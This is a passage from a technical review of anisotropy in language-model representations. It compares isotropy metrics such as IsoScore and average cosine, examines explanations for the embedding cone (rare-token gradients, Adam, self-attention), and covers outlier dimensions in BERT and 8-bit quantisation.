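| Intrinsic dimension | 100 | **100** | 1 | **100** |
| IsoScore | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0.002 |

Average cosine and IsoScore give opposite results for the offset ball and the centred line. The ball's average cosine is 0.90 because its mean has a squared length of 900 and its total variance is only 100, but its IsoScore is high because its variance is the same in every direction. On the line, cosines of 1 and −1 cancel out, as they did in the GPT-2 clusters that Rajaee and Pilehvar centred, but the IsoScore is low because all the variance lies in one direction.

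The spike appears in only one random pair in 5,000, so it barely affects average cosine. But it adds $3000^2/10{,}000 = 900$ to the variance in its direction, where the other vectors contribute 1. It has little effect on intrinsic dimension because it is one point among 10,000. The table lists true dimensions, and estimates from real samples would be lower. Rudman and colleagues found that a related estimator underestimates the true dimension even for an isotropic Gaussian, and by more as the number of dimensions grows.

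### The tests behind IsoScore

Rudman and colleagues set six requirements for a measure of isotropy and found that IsoScore met all of them when they compared it with average cosine, the partition score, intrinsic dimension and the variance share of the top few components.

| Requirement | Test cloud | Measures that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the mean changes nothing | Round, 10 dimensions; mean of each coordinate from 0 to 20 | Cosine, partition |
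| Rescaling the variance changes nothing | Round, 5 dimensions; variance from 1 to 25 | Cosine, partition |
| The score falls as one variance grows | 10 dimensions; one variance from 1 to 75 | Cosine, intrinsic dimension, variance share |
| Rotation changes nothing | Correlated, 2 dimensions; turned by 120° and 240° | Partition |
| The score rises linearly with the dimensions used | 25 dimensions; 1 to 25 of them in use | All four |
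| A small subgroup does not dominate | 1,000 points on a line, plus up to 150,000 in a 3-dimensional ball | Cosine, variance share |

The requirements come from the covariance definition, so a score built on that definition was bound to do well on them. They show that average cosine doesn't measure spread, but whether a study needs to measure spread depends on its question. A researcher deciding whether to trust cosine similarities between sentences, for example, needs to know about the mean vector.

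The partition score probably fails the rotation test because of a coding error. The test cloud has variances of 1.8 and 0.2 along its principal axes, so the score should be $e^{-0.8} = 0.449$. Rotation shouldn't change the score, because the eigenvectors rotate with the cloud. Rudman and colleagues report 0.445 before rotation and 0.673 and 0.669 after. Using the rows of the eigenvector matrix instead of the columns would give 0.449 before rotation and $e^{-0.4} = 0.670$ after, which is close to all three reported figures.

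The subgroup test uses a line of many moderate-sized points, so it also leaves out the case that matters most for transformers, a rare but very large vector. In the ball with a spike, a single such vector among 10,000 lowers IsoScore from 1 to 0.002, so IsoScore is not robust to spike tokens.

### Small samples and IsoScore*

A small sample makes a cloud look less isotropic than it is. Chance makes some directions vary more than others, and $N$ centred vectors can't span more than $N-1$ dimensions. For Gaussian data, the participation ratio of a sample is roughly given by

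$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, demonstrated the bias with a 768-dimensional Gaussian whose true IsoScore is 0.86. By the formula, a sample of 700 points would score only about 0.44. They wanted to adjust isotropy during training, where a model sees a small batch at a time, so they developed a variant called IsoScore*. It mixes the batch's covariance matrix with one from a much larger reference sample $S$:

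$$\Sigma_\zeta = (1-\zeta)\,\Sigma_X + \zeta\,\Sigma_S$$

IsoScore* then takes the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_\zeta$ as the variances and continues from step 3. At $\zeta = 0$ it is ordinary IsoScore, and at $\zeta = 1$ the batch has no influence. One passage in the paper swaps the two weights, but its algorithm and experiments use this form. In the paper's training runs, the reference sample held 250,000 token vectors and was recomputed after every epoch because the model was changing.

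Rudman and Eickhoff warn that the bias affects nearly all earlier work. Judging by the formula, it probably matters mainly for clouds that are close to isotropic. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) computes IsoScore from 5,000 token vectors per layer. With 4,096 coordinates, a perfectly isotropic cloud would score 0.55 on a sample of that size instead of 1. But if the true participation ratio were 5, the sample estimate would be 4.995.

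Spike tokens cause a different sampling problem, which the formula doesn't cover. A random sample of 1,000 vectors from the ball with a spike would miss the spike nine times out of ten and score about 0.91, while a sample that included the spike would score 0.0002.

Average cosine needs far fewer vectors. Rudman and colleagues found much lower average cosines than earlier studies and suggested that sampling noise explained the difference, since they used 250,000 pairs and others used as few as 1,000. But cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the standard error for 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03, however many coordinates the vectors have. That is too small to explain a large gap, and a difference in texts or in the choice of tokens seems more likely.

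### Choices that change the score but not the model

Razzhigaev and colleagues centre the vectors by subtracting the mean before they compute the top share. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites them for the measure but defines it on the raw vectors. Both papers call the result "anisotropy". The offset ball scores 0.01 with centring and 0.90 without it. The ball with a spike also scores 0.90 without centring, so a high uncentred top share could come from either a mean offset or a spike token.

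Subtracting the mean also usually brings average cosine similarity close to 0, but it doesn't change the covariance matrix. Rudman and colleagues therefore reject the claim, which they attribute to Biś and colleagues, that subtracting the mean restores isotropy in BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

Including the first token in the sample can make PC1 dominate, as in Llama-3.1-8B, and can change the pattern across layers. According to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the length of the first token's vector in GPT-2 Small grows sharply at layer 2 and returns towards its original value in the final layers. A plot of top share against depth that includes this token may mostly show changes in that vector's length.

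Isotropy scores can differ greatly before and after normalisation. For the ball with a spike, RMSNorm with all gains at 1 shrinks the spike from 3,000 to 10 and raises IsoScore from 0.002 to almost 1. The block that takes the normalised vectors as input therefore receives a nearly round cloud.

Rotating the cloud changes the variance of individual coordinates but not cosines or singular values, so IsoScore first rotates the cloud to its principal components. Without that step, points on a line along the diagonal of the space would have the same variance in every coordinate and score a perfect 1.

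### Published claims that depend on the metric

Ethayarajh concluded from average cosine similarities that higher layers are generally more anisotropic, and Cai and colleagues found the same pattern. Rudman and colleagues measured GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT on Wikipedia text and found no significant fall in IsoScore from earlier to later layers, with every model scoring below 0.18 throughout. Both findings can be true, because the mean offset may grow with depth while the spread, already very uneven, does not change.

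Pythia, a family of open language models, has been classified as both isotropic and anisotropic. *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) describes the large Pythia models as isotropic, meaning that their representations are spread uniformly around the origin, and reports that training tunes the final LayerNorm towards this. But Razzhigaev and colleagues report that Pythia-2.8B's top share grows during training and then levels off. In all the text-generating models they examined, the share peaks in the middle layers. *Shape of Learning*, a summary from AIRI, where several of them work, puts it close to 1 there. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also report very low entropy in the middle layers of two Pythia models, at the layers where the first token's vector becomes enormous. These studies differ in measure, in layer and in how much weight they give to spike tokens,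 so whether Pythia counts as isotropic depends on all three choices.

A training penalty can also succeed on one measure and fail on another. CosReg penalizes high average cosine similarity to make representations more isotropic. Rudman and Eickhoff applied it while training BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT to classify film reviews. It shifted the mean of the representations, mainly in one coordinate, but the last layers still scored only 0.004 to 0.007 on IsoScore*.

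Two measures can disagree about which set of vectors is more isotropic even when both respond to the mean. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* reports an average cosine of 0.34 for English text in BERT and 0.27 for Arabic text in multilingual BERT, which makes the Arabic vectors look more isotropic. The partition scores are $2.4\times10^{-5}$ for English and $1.6\times10^{-5}$ for Arabic, which makes the English vectors look more isotropic.

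Such reversals are unusual. Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, compared the two measures across 80 combinations of model, layer choice, dataset and transformation. They found a correlation of 0.96, which they took as a sign that the measures are coherent. But a mean offset drives both measures, so the correlation is weak evidence about the spread.

### What to report

A claim about isotropy needs at least two numbers, one for the mean's offset from the origin and one for the spread. Average cosine, or the ratio $\gamma$ of the mean's length to the standard deviation, measures the offset. IsoScore or PC1's share of the variance, computed on centred vectors, measures the spread. Each should be reported with and without spike tokens, because a single vector can determine the result. For example, it takes both an average cosine of 0.90 and an IsoScore of 1 to identify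 a round cloud far from the origin.

Readers also need to know which layer the vectors come from, whether they were taken before or after normalisation, whether each represents a single token or a pooled text, and how many there are compared with the number of coordinates. A partition score means little without the typical vector length and the set of directions tried. For entropy and effective rank, readers need to know whether the matrix holds one prompt or many, since a matrix built from a single 50-token prompt can't have an effective rank above 50.

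## Why the cone forms

A narrow cone comes from a large mean offset, meaning that the average vector lies far from the origin. Researchers have attributed this offset to the training signal that rare tokens receive, the Adam optimizer, self-attention, and a tendency of early training to reinforce directions that already dominate. Several of these explanations could hold at once, because they concern different vectors. The work on rare tokens and on Adam is about the output embedding table, and the rest is mainly about hidden states. Many models use *weight tying*, in which one table supplies both the input and the output embeddings, so whatever shapes the output embeddings also shapes the vectors that enter the first layer.

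### The softmax gradient and rare tokens

A language model scores each token $i$ in its vocabulary by the logit $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{h}$, where $\mathbf{h}$ is the final hidden state and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the token's output embedding. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p_i$. If the correct next token is $t$, the loss is $L=-\log p_t$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{w}_i} = (p_i-\delta_{it})\,\mathbf{h}$$

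where $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so the correct token's embedding moves towards $\mathbf{h}$ and every other embedding moves directly away from it. A token that appears once in a million positions gets one pull for every 999,999 pushes, though each push is small. Rare tokens all get their pushes from nearly the same hidden states, so they move in nearly the same direction.

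Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, built the first detailed explanation of the cone on this gradient. In a translation transformer with tied weights, they found that almost every pair of embeddings had a positive cosine. They then analysed an extreme case, a token that never appears in the training text. With everything else fixed, its embedding $\mathbf{w}$ affects the loss only through

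$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\left(e^{\mathbf{h}_m\cdot\mathbf{w}}+C_m\right)$$

where $C_m$ is the sum of the other tokens' exponentials. Each term shrinks as $\mathbf{h}_m\cdot\mathbf{w}$ falls. Suppose there is a direction $\mathbf{v}$ with $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_m<0$ for every hidden state. Moving $\mathbf{w}$ along $\mathbf{v}$ then always lowers the loss, and the best embedding lies infinitely far away.

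They prove that such a direction exists if and only if the origin lies outside the convex hull of the hidden states, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the origin is in the hull, some weighted average $\sum_m\alpha_m\mathbf{h}_m$ is zero. Then $\sum_m\alpha_m\,\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_m$ is also zero for any $\mathbf{v}$, so the $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_m$ cannot all be negative. If the origin is outside the hull, some plane through the origin has all the hidden states on one side, and $\mathbf{v}$ is the perpendicular that points to the other side.

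Gao and colleagues argue that LayerNorm nearly always makes the condition true. Before LayerNorm applies its gains $g_j$ and biases $b_j$, the coordinates of its output add up to zero. Every final hidden state therefore satisfies

$$\sum_j \frac{h_j}{g_j} = \sum_j \frac{b_j}{g_j}$$

The vector $(1/g_1,\dots,1/g_d)$ has the same dot product with every hidden state. Unless that product is zero, either this vector or its negative is a suitable $\mathbf{v}$.

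This argument does not carry over to Llama or Qwen, because RMSNorm neither subtracts the average nor adds a bias. Their hidden states have to lie to one side of the origin for some other reason. If they pointed evenly in all directions, their convex hull would almost certainly contain the origin once there were many more than $2d$ of them (about 8,000 for $d=4{,}096$). So without LayerNorm, the theorem explains the cone of embeddings only by assuming that the hidden states already lie to one side of the origin.

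Real rare tokens appear occasionally. For these, Gao and colleagues split the loss into one part from sentences without the token and another from the small share $\varepsilon$ of sentences with it, and bound how far the second part can move the optimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the optimum approaches the one for an absent token. Two rare tokens are absent from almost the same sentences, so their embeddings should end up close together. The bound assumes that the first part of the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. A loss that flattens out towards infinity doesn't meet this assumption, so the result needs an extra condition, such as a penalty on long embeddings.

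### Freezing the rare tokens

In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested the role of rare tokens. They trained a six-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and tracked the embeddings during the first steps. The embeddings of the rarest fifth of the vocabulary split off from the cloud first, and those of the other tokens followed. They then retrained the model with the rare embeddings frozen at their random starting values. The table gives the partition score, which is near 1 for an isotropic cloud centred at the origin, and perplexity, the exponential of the average loss.

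| Token group | Score, normal | Score, frozen | Perplexity, normal | Perplexity, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (30%) | 0.43 | 0.84 | 16.6 | 16.5 |
| Medium (50%) | 0.29 | 0.65 | 224 | 234 |
| Rare (20%) | 0.20 | 0.83 | 814 | 3,018 |
| All | 0.29 | 0.74 | 20.8 | 20.8 |

The rare group's improvement means little, since its embeddings were frozen at random values and random vectors are nearly isotropic. But the frequent tokens trained as usual, and their score doubled. When Yu and colleagues unfroze the rare embeddings partway through training, the rare group's score fell steeply, and the frequent group's score then fell too. The partition score also depends on vector length, so some of these changes may reflect the length of the embeddings rather than the width of the cone.

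They next split the gradient of a rare embedding into three parts: a pull towards contexts where the token is correct, a push away from contexts where a common token is correct, and a push away from contexts where another rare token is correct. Blocking only the push away from other rare tokens' contexts barely changed the overall score, which went from 0.29 to 0.32. Blocking the push away from common tokens' contexts raised the score and cut rare-token perplexity almost tenfold.

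Their remedy, adaptive gradient gating, weakens that push for tokens that have rarely appeared in recent batches. In a separate set of runs, it raised the partition score from 0.38 to 0.81 and lowered rare-token perplexity from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51. The experiments are good evidence that pushes on rare tokens drive the cone in the embedding table, but they do not explain why the frequent tokens follow.

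### Why a cosine penalty is not enough

Gao and colleagues proposed CosReg, which adds $\gamma$ times the average cosine between embeddings to the loss. With it, their English–German translation score rose from 27.3 to 28.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020) proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the penalty can leave the underlying problem unsolved. Cosine depends only on an embedding's direction, so the penalty doesn't stop an absent token's embedding from growing without limit. It can influence the direction only weakly, because the part of the penalty that involves any one token varies by at most about $4\gamma/V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size.

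Even with the cosine penalty, the best embedding for an absent token can still be infinitely long. Training pulls the embeddings of ordinary tokens towards their hidden states, so their average direction may have a positive dot product with every hidden state. If so, lengthening the absent token's embedding in the opposite direction keeps lowering the original loss, and that direction also gives the lowest possible cosine penalty.

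Zhang and colleagues also prove a more general condition, which amounts to requiring that the model give the token an average probability above about $4\gamma/V$. With $\gamma=1$, that is four times the average over the vocabulary, so at most a quarter of all tokens can meet the condition, and rare tokens should be the least likely to meet it. Yet the paper reports that many low-frequency tokens met it in models trained with CosReg. That is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic, which makes this result less convincing than the case described above.

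They also found little benefit from CosReg when they reran the comparison with identical software. On the Penn Treebank, a standard set of newspaper text, CosReg lowered test perplexity from 57.27 to 57.18 in one recurrent model and raised it from 54.64 to 54.73 in another. Upgrading the software library alone had changed test perplexity by 1.24.

### Adam and the mean embedding

The rare-token explanation has a gap. Adding up the gradient over the whole vocabulary gives

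$$\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{w}_i} = \Big(\sum_i p_i - 1\Big)\mathbf{h} = 0$$

The pull on the correct token's embedding exactly balances the pushes on all the others. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out that plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore cannot move the mean of the output embeddings, because it moves every embedding by the same multiple of its gradient. Adding momentum does not change this. Rare tokens could still bunch together under SGD, but other tokens would have to balance them on the opposite side of the mean.

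Language model training usually uses Adam rather than SGD. Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient (the *second moment*). Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that a token's second moment is roughly proportional to its frequency (average $R^2=0.85$). For the same gradient, Adam's step is therefore about 100 times larger for a token that is 10,000 times rarer. Adam enlarges the pushes on rare tokens far more than the pulls on common ones, so the updates no longer cancel and the mean moves away from the hidden states.

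This movement doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because adding a vector $\mathbf{c}$ to every output embedding adds the same amount, $\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{h}$, to every logit. The mean embedding can therefore drift a long way without changing the loss, unless weight decay shrinks the embeddings or weight tying makes the model use the same table for its input embeddings.

To test the argument, *Coupled Adam* makes one change to Adam, replacing each token's second moment with the average over the vocabulary so that all embeddings share a learning rate. The experiments used pairs of models with tied weights, trained with ordinary Adam for everything except the embeddings. The offset in the table is the mean-norm ratio of the embeddings.

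| Parameters | Training tokens | Offset, Adam | Offset, Coupled Adam | Loss, Adam | Loss, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 20B | 0.82 | 0.03 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 760M | 20B | 0.73 | 0.01 | 2.68 | 2.65 |
| 1.3B | 26B | 0.45 | 0.03 | 2.433 | 2.448 |
| 1.3B | 105B | 0.43 | 0.09 | 2.278 | 2.277 |
| 2.6B | 52B | 0.40 | 0.06 | 2.257 | 2.273 |
| 2.6B | 210B | 0.41 | 0.14 | 2.131 | 2.129 |

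Coupled Adam nearly eliminates the offset in the small models and shrinks it by at least two-thirds in the large ones. In the 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the correlation between an embedding's length and its token's frequency was −0.66 with ordinary Adam and 0.77 with Coupled Adam. Rarer tokens therefore tend to have longer vectors under ordinary Adam, as one would expect if large steps had carried them away. SGD gave an offset of 0.01 to 0.02 in the same small architecture, but its loss was higher than with Coupled Adam.

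A small change to the optimizer removes most of the effect, which is the strongest causal evidence for any of the explanations. The remaining offset grows with model size and training data. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect, but did not test, that weight tying causes it, since a tied table also receives gradients from its use as an input table, and those gradients need not cancel.

A cone can also form without Adam's unequal steps. Skip-gram trains with a separate yes-or-no decision for each negative sample instead of one softmax over the vocabulary, so its pushes and pulls need not balance in the first place. That fits Mimno and Thompson's finding that more negative samples strengthen the cone.

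The pattern in input tables also fits this explanation. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, conclude that a table shared by the input and output is shaped mainly by its output role. If so, tied tables should have narrower cones than separate input tables, which the softmax gradient does not reach directly. Of the six input tables that Shravan measured, the three tied ones have the highest average cosines. They also belong to the three smallest models, so model size could be the reason.

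### Cones in speech and vision models

Rare tokens do not fully explain the cone, because it also appears in models without large vocabularies. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) first examined the hidden states of four language models that read characters or bytes instead of subwords: CharacterBERT, CANINE, MANTa-LM and ByT5. All had a clearly raised average cosine similarity in at least one layer. The models that also predict characters or bytes seemed to have the narrowest cones, and the average was extremely high in ByT5's decoder.

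Using bytes does not entirely remove the frequency problem, because some bytes are far more common than others and 13 of the 256 possible values never occur in valid UTF-8 text. The results on speech are therefore stronger evidence. In wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, every layer had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Image models varied more. BEiT and DeiT had cones in some layers, but ViT had low average cosines in every layer and MiT was close to isotropic.

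Of the convolutional image networks, only ResNet-50 had a cone. Godey and colleagues take this contrast with transformers as a sign that self-attention causes the cone. But CvT, one of the convolutional networks without a cone, also uses self-attention. CvT and MiT show that attention does not always produce a cone. Attention isn't necessary for a cone either, since Wagh and Singh found near-parallel states in Mamba, which has no attention.

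They studied the architecture without training by feeding random embeddings through a single transformer block with BERT's starting weights, after adding the same vector to every embedding. The average cosine was slightly higher in the output than in the input, however large the added vector was. As the vector grew, attention became sharper, meaning that each token focused on fewer others. They suggest that training favours sharp attention and that the cone is a side effect.

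Checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of BERT models with published training histories, fit this idea in part. During training, the average query and average key of each attention head drifted away from the origin along a shared line. The two tended to point in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones. Over the same period, attention became sharper in every layer.

However, the alignment of the two averages cannot sharpen attention by itself. Write each query as $\mathbf{q}_i=\bar{\mathbf{q}}+\mathbf{q}'_i$ and each key as $\mathbf{k}_j=\bar{\mathbf{k}}+\mathbf{k}'_j$, so that the primed vectors are deviations from the averages. Then

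$$\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j = \mathbf{q}_i\cdot\bar{\mathbf{k}} + \bar{\mathbf{q}}\cdot\mathbf{k}'_j + \mathbf{q}'_i\cdot\mathbf{k}'_j$$

The first term is the same for every key $j$, so it cancels in the softmax and the average key has no effect on the attention weights. A large average query does affect them, through the second term, because it raises the scores of the same keys for every token. The drift can therefore sharpen attention, but towards the same few tokens for every query, which is closer to an attention sink than to selecting tokens by relevance.

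Godey and colleagues also question whether a cone always comes from a mean offset. In some models, such as HuBERT and Whisper-base, they found no significant correlation across layers between average cosine and the length of the mean vector. But average cosine depends on the mean's length relative to the lengths of the vectors, so the missing correlation shows only that raw length is a poor measure of the offset. They acknowledge that their correlations do not identify causes, and that sharp attention might be possible without a cone.

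### The Pythia models

Machina and Mercer dispute the claim that anisotropy is inherent to transformers, citing the large Pythia models as isotropic counterexamples. They also report that anisotropic models do not develop during training as earlier theories describe. Whether Pythia counts as isotropic depends on the metric and the layer, but even if it is isotropic only at the output of the final LayerNorm, that is a problem for several explanations of the cone.

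Pythia has self-attention and a softmax over a vocabulary with many rare tokens, and it was trained with Adam. It also has LayerNorm with biases, so it almost certainly meets the condition in Gao and colleagues' theorem. Since Pythia's hidden states don't form a narrow cone, that condition must be too weak to predict one. It requires only that all the hidden states lie on one side of some plane through the origin, so a nearly round cloud that just misses the origin satisfies it as well as a tight cone.

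Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk report that Machina and Mercer attribute Pythia's isotropy to its separate input and output tables. With separate tables, Adam's effect would still reach the output table but not the input embeddings. Separate tables are also not enough to keep hidden states out of a cone. Qwen3-8B has them, and Holmström and colleagues found its hidden states almost parallel.

### Syntax and early training

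Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, look for a cause in the geometry of language data and the way gradients respond to it. They start from earlier evidence that grammatical structure occupies prominent, roughly linear subspaces of a model's representations. They assume that, near any given point, representations lie close to a smooth curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. The argument then runs as follows:

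1. Representations of frequent tokens stay close to a central point $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. Call the typical distance $t$.
2. Close to $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, the surface looks almost flat. A step of size $t$ along it moves a vector by about $t$ in directions tangent to the surface, but only by an amount proportional to $t^2$ in the directions into which the surface bends.
3. The gradient of a weight matrix is a product of its input and an error signal. Weights that respond to tangent directions therefore get updates proportional to $t$, and weights that respond to the other directions get updates proportional to $t^2$.
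4. After each update the layer responds more strongly to tangent directions, so later gradients favour them again. Attention and residual connections pass the imbalance on to later layers.

For the first step, they followed token embeddings across training checkpoints. In Pythia and SmolLM2, frequent tokens strayed less from their average positions, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. In EuroBERT, which is trained to fill in masked words on a balanced mix of languages, the correlation was −0.2 in the smaller model and 0.1 in the larger one. This distance measures how much a token's embedding moves during training, not how much its hidden states vary between contexts, and the argument holds only if that variation follows the same pattern.

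They then tested the gradients of ten models. For a given layer and token, they estimated the tangent directions from the main principal components of activations at early checkpoints, and compared the gradient along them with the gradient along an equal number of other directions. Early in training, the tangent directions usually had at least ten times as much gradient energy per dimension. The ratio tended to fall later, for example from 20.6 to 1.6 in the last layer of EuroBERT-610M. Removing the tangent directions from the early gradients in that layer also made them more isotropic, raising IsoScore* by 23%, while removing the comparison directions lowered it by 0.2%.

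Much of this result would appear even if the geometric theory were wrong. Each gradient is a sum of products of an error signal and a centred activation. If the errors were random, gradient energy in any direction would still be proportional to the activations' variance in that direction, so it would be greatest along the top principal components, which are by definition the directions of greatest variance. The tests confirm that gradients follow the dominant directions of the activations, but not that those directions encode syntax or that frequent tokens create them.

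The theory also concerns a different property from the cone. Because it starts by subtracting $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, it could explain why activations vary mainly in a few directions, but not why $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is far from the origin. Bernas and colleagues limit their claim to small distances and early training, and leave open how the loss later strengthens some directions over others.

### From the embedding table to the hidden states

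The rare-token and Adam explanations complement each other for the output embedding table, and for the input table in models that tie the two. The softmax gradient pushes rare tokens away from the hidden states, and Adam's unequal steps keep those pushes from cancelling out. Intervention experiments support both explanations.

The offset of the table doesn't automatically carry over to the hidden states. The step that gradient descent takes on a final hidden state is proportional to

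$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{w}_t - \sum_i p_i\mathbf{w}_i$$

A vector shared by all the output embeddings appears in both terms and cancels, so it exerts no force on $\mathbf{h}$. Differences between rare and frequent tokens do exert one. At the start of training, the model gives all $V$ tokens about the same probability. If $f_i$ is the frequency of token $i$, the average of this step over the training text is then about

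$$\sum_i \left(f_i - \tfrac{1}{V}\right)\mathbf{w}_i$$

This pushes the hidden states towards the embeddings of frequent tokens and away from those of rare ones, whatever the context. The push lasts until the model's average predictions match the token frequencies. Many language models have no separate bias for each output token, so a component shared by all hidden states is a natural way to make common tokens more likely in every context. This shared component also gives the embeddings of rare tokens a common direction to move away from. A cone of hidden states and a cone of embeddings could therefore reinforce each other.

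This derivation shows that the softmax can start a cone in the hidden states, but not how much of the observed cone the softmax causes. It would apply to byte-level models, whose tokens also differ in frequency, but not to wav2vec 2.0, which learns from audio without predicting text. Cones in wav2vec 2.0 must have another cause, plausibly the drift of queries. Tangent-biased gradients are compatible with both explanations because they affect the spread around the mean.

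Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk report only the geometry of the embeddings. An obvious next experiment would compare the hidden states of models trained with Adam and with Coupled Adam. If the hidden states still formed a cone when the embeddings no longer did, the cause would have to lie elsewhere in the network.

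## Outlier dimensions

An outlier dimension is a fixed coordinate that is unusually large in magnitude across most tokens. It can have a large mean, a large variance or both. A coordinate that stays between 19 and 21 has a large mean and a small variance, so it contributes to the mean offset, and subtracting the mean removes that contribution. If a coordinate is instead 20 on half the tokens and −20 on the rest, its mean is zero and its variance is large. PC1 tends to align with such a coordinate, and subtracting the mean leaves it unchanged.

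Many papers measure only a coordinate's size, such as its root mean square $s_j$ across tokens. Since $s_j^2 = \mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2$, where $\mu_j$ is the coordinate's mean and $\sigma_j$ its standard deviation, both of these coordinates have $s_j \approx 20$.

### Discovery in BERT

Unlike Llama, BERT adds each block's output to the residual stream and then normalises the sum, so LayerNorm's gains $g_j$ and biases $b_j$ directly scale and shift the stream's coordinates. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for coordinates whose gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base they found two, 308 and 381. They then set the gain and bias of both coordinates to zero in all 12 layers, changing 48 of the model's 110 million parameters.

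The table shows the loss on predicting masked words in Wikipedia text. For comparison, they also zeroed equal numbers of randomly chosen coordinates.

| Model | Coordinates zeroed | Loss, intact | Loss, random coordinates | Loss, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 2 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
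| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

Parameter size only partly explained the damage. Zeroing BERT-base's 24 largest gains and their biases, wherever they occurred, raised the loss only to 2.74, and zeroing the 24 largest biases and their gains raised it to 3.42. Zeroing the same coordinate in every layer did the most damage.

Zeroing both outliers in fine-tuned BERT-base models cut accuracy by 27.9 points on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the same two coordinates before fine-tuning, no task lost more than 2.9 points, so the model can learn to do without them. GPT-2 was more robust. Removing one coordinate raised its loss from 3.0 to 3.2, but removing six multiplied its perplexity by more than 300.

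Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, independently found outliers by looking at activations. In RoBERTa-base, coordinate 588 was the largest in every vector and coordinate 77 was the smallest in 88% of them. Kovaleva and colleagues' parameter test identifies the same two coordinates. In BERT-base, Luo and colleagues found that coordinate 557 was the smallest in 96.6% of vectors. This coordinate probably differs from 308 and 381 because separately trained copies of BERT develop outliers in different coordinates.

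"Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings" traces the outliers in BERT and RoBERTa to position embeddings, the learned vectors added to the input to mark each token's place. Coordinate 588 is the largest in 99.8% of RoBERTa's position embeddings from the fourth onwards. The outliers also contributed most to the predictions of a linear classifier trained to predict a token's position from its hidden state. But the classifier had no bias term, and a large, nearly constant coordinate can stand in for one. This lets the classifier favour common positions even if the coordinate contains no information about the token's own position.

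In a more direct test, Luo and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base from scratch with and without position embeddings. Only the model with position embeddings developed outliers. However, the model without them could not use word order and had a perplexity of 354, compared with 4.3 for the model with them, so it may have lacked outliers because it had learned so little. Position embeddings cannot be a general cause, since GPT-J and LLaMA2 have outlier dimensions but encode position by rotating queries and keys instead of adding vectors to the residual stream.

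### Growth with model size

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) encountered outliers while trying to run language models with 8-bit integers (*LLM.int8()*). A simple way to convert values to 8 bits is to divide them all by the largest magnitude and round the results to 255 evenly spaced levels. If one coordinate reaches 60, ordinary values between −3.5 and 3.5 fall on only 15 of those levels.

They counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and on at least 6% of tokens. They measured the inputs to matrix multiplications, not the residual stream. All the models in this table except GPT-J come from one family, trained with the Fairseq software.

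| Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Tokens affected | Median of the most common outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | −23 |
| 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
| 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| 6B (GPT-J) | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
| 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

Dettmers and colleagues describe a sudden shift in how widespread outliers are between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, but the models they compare at those sizes come from different families. Within the Fairseq family, the shift could fall anywhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion. They also report that outliers grow smoothly as perplexity falls, although the increase is still steep between perplexities of 13.8 and 13.3. Smaller models also have outliers. Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 coordinates per layer that exceeded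 6 at least once in a model with 200 million parameters.

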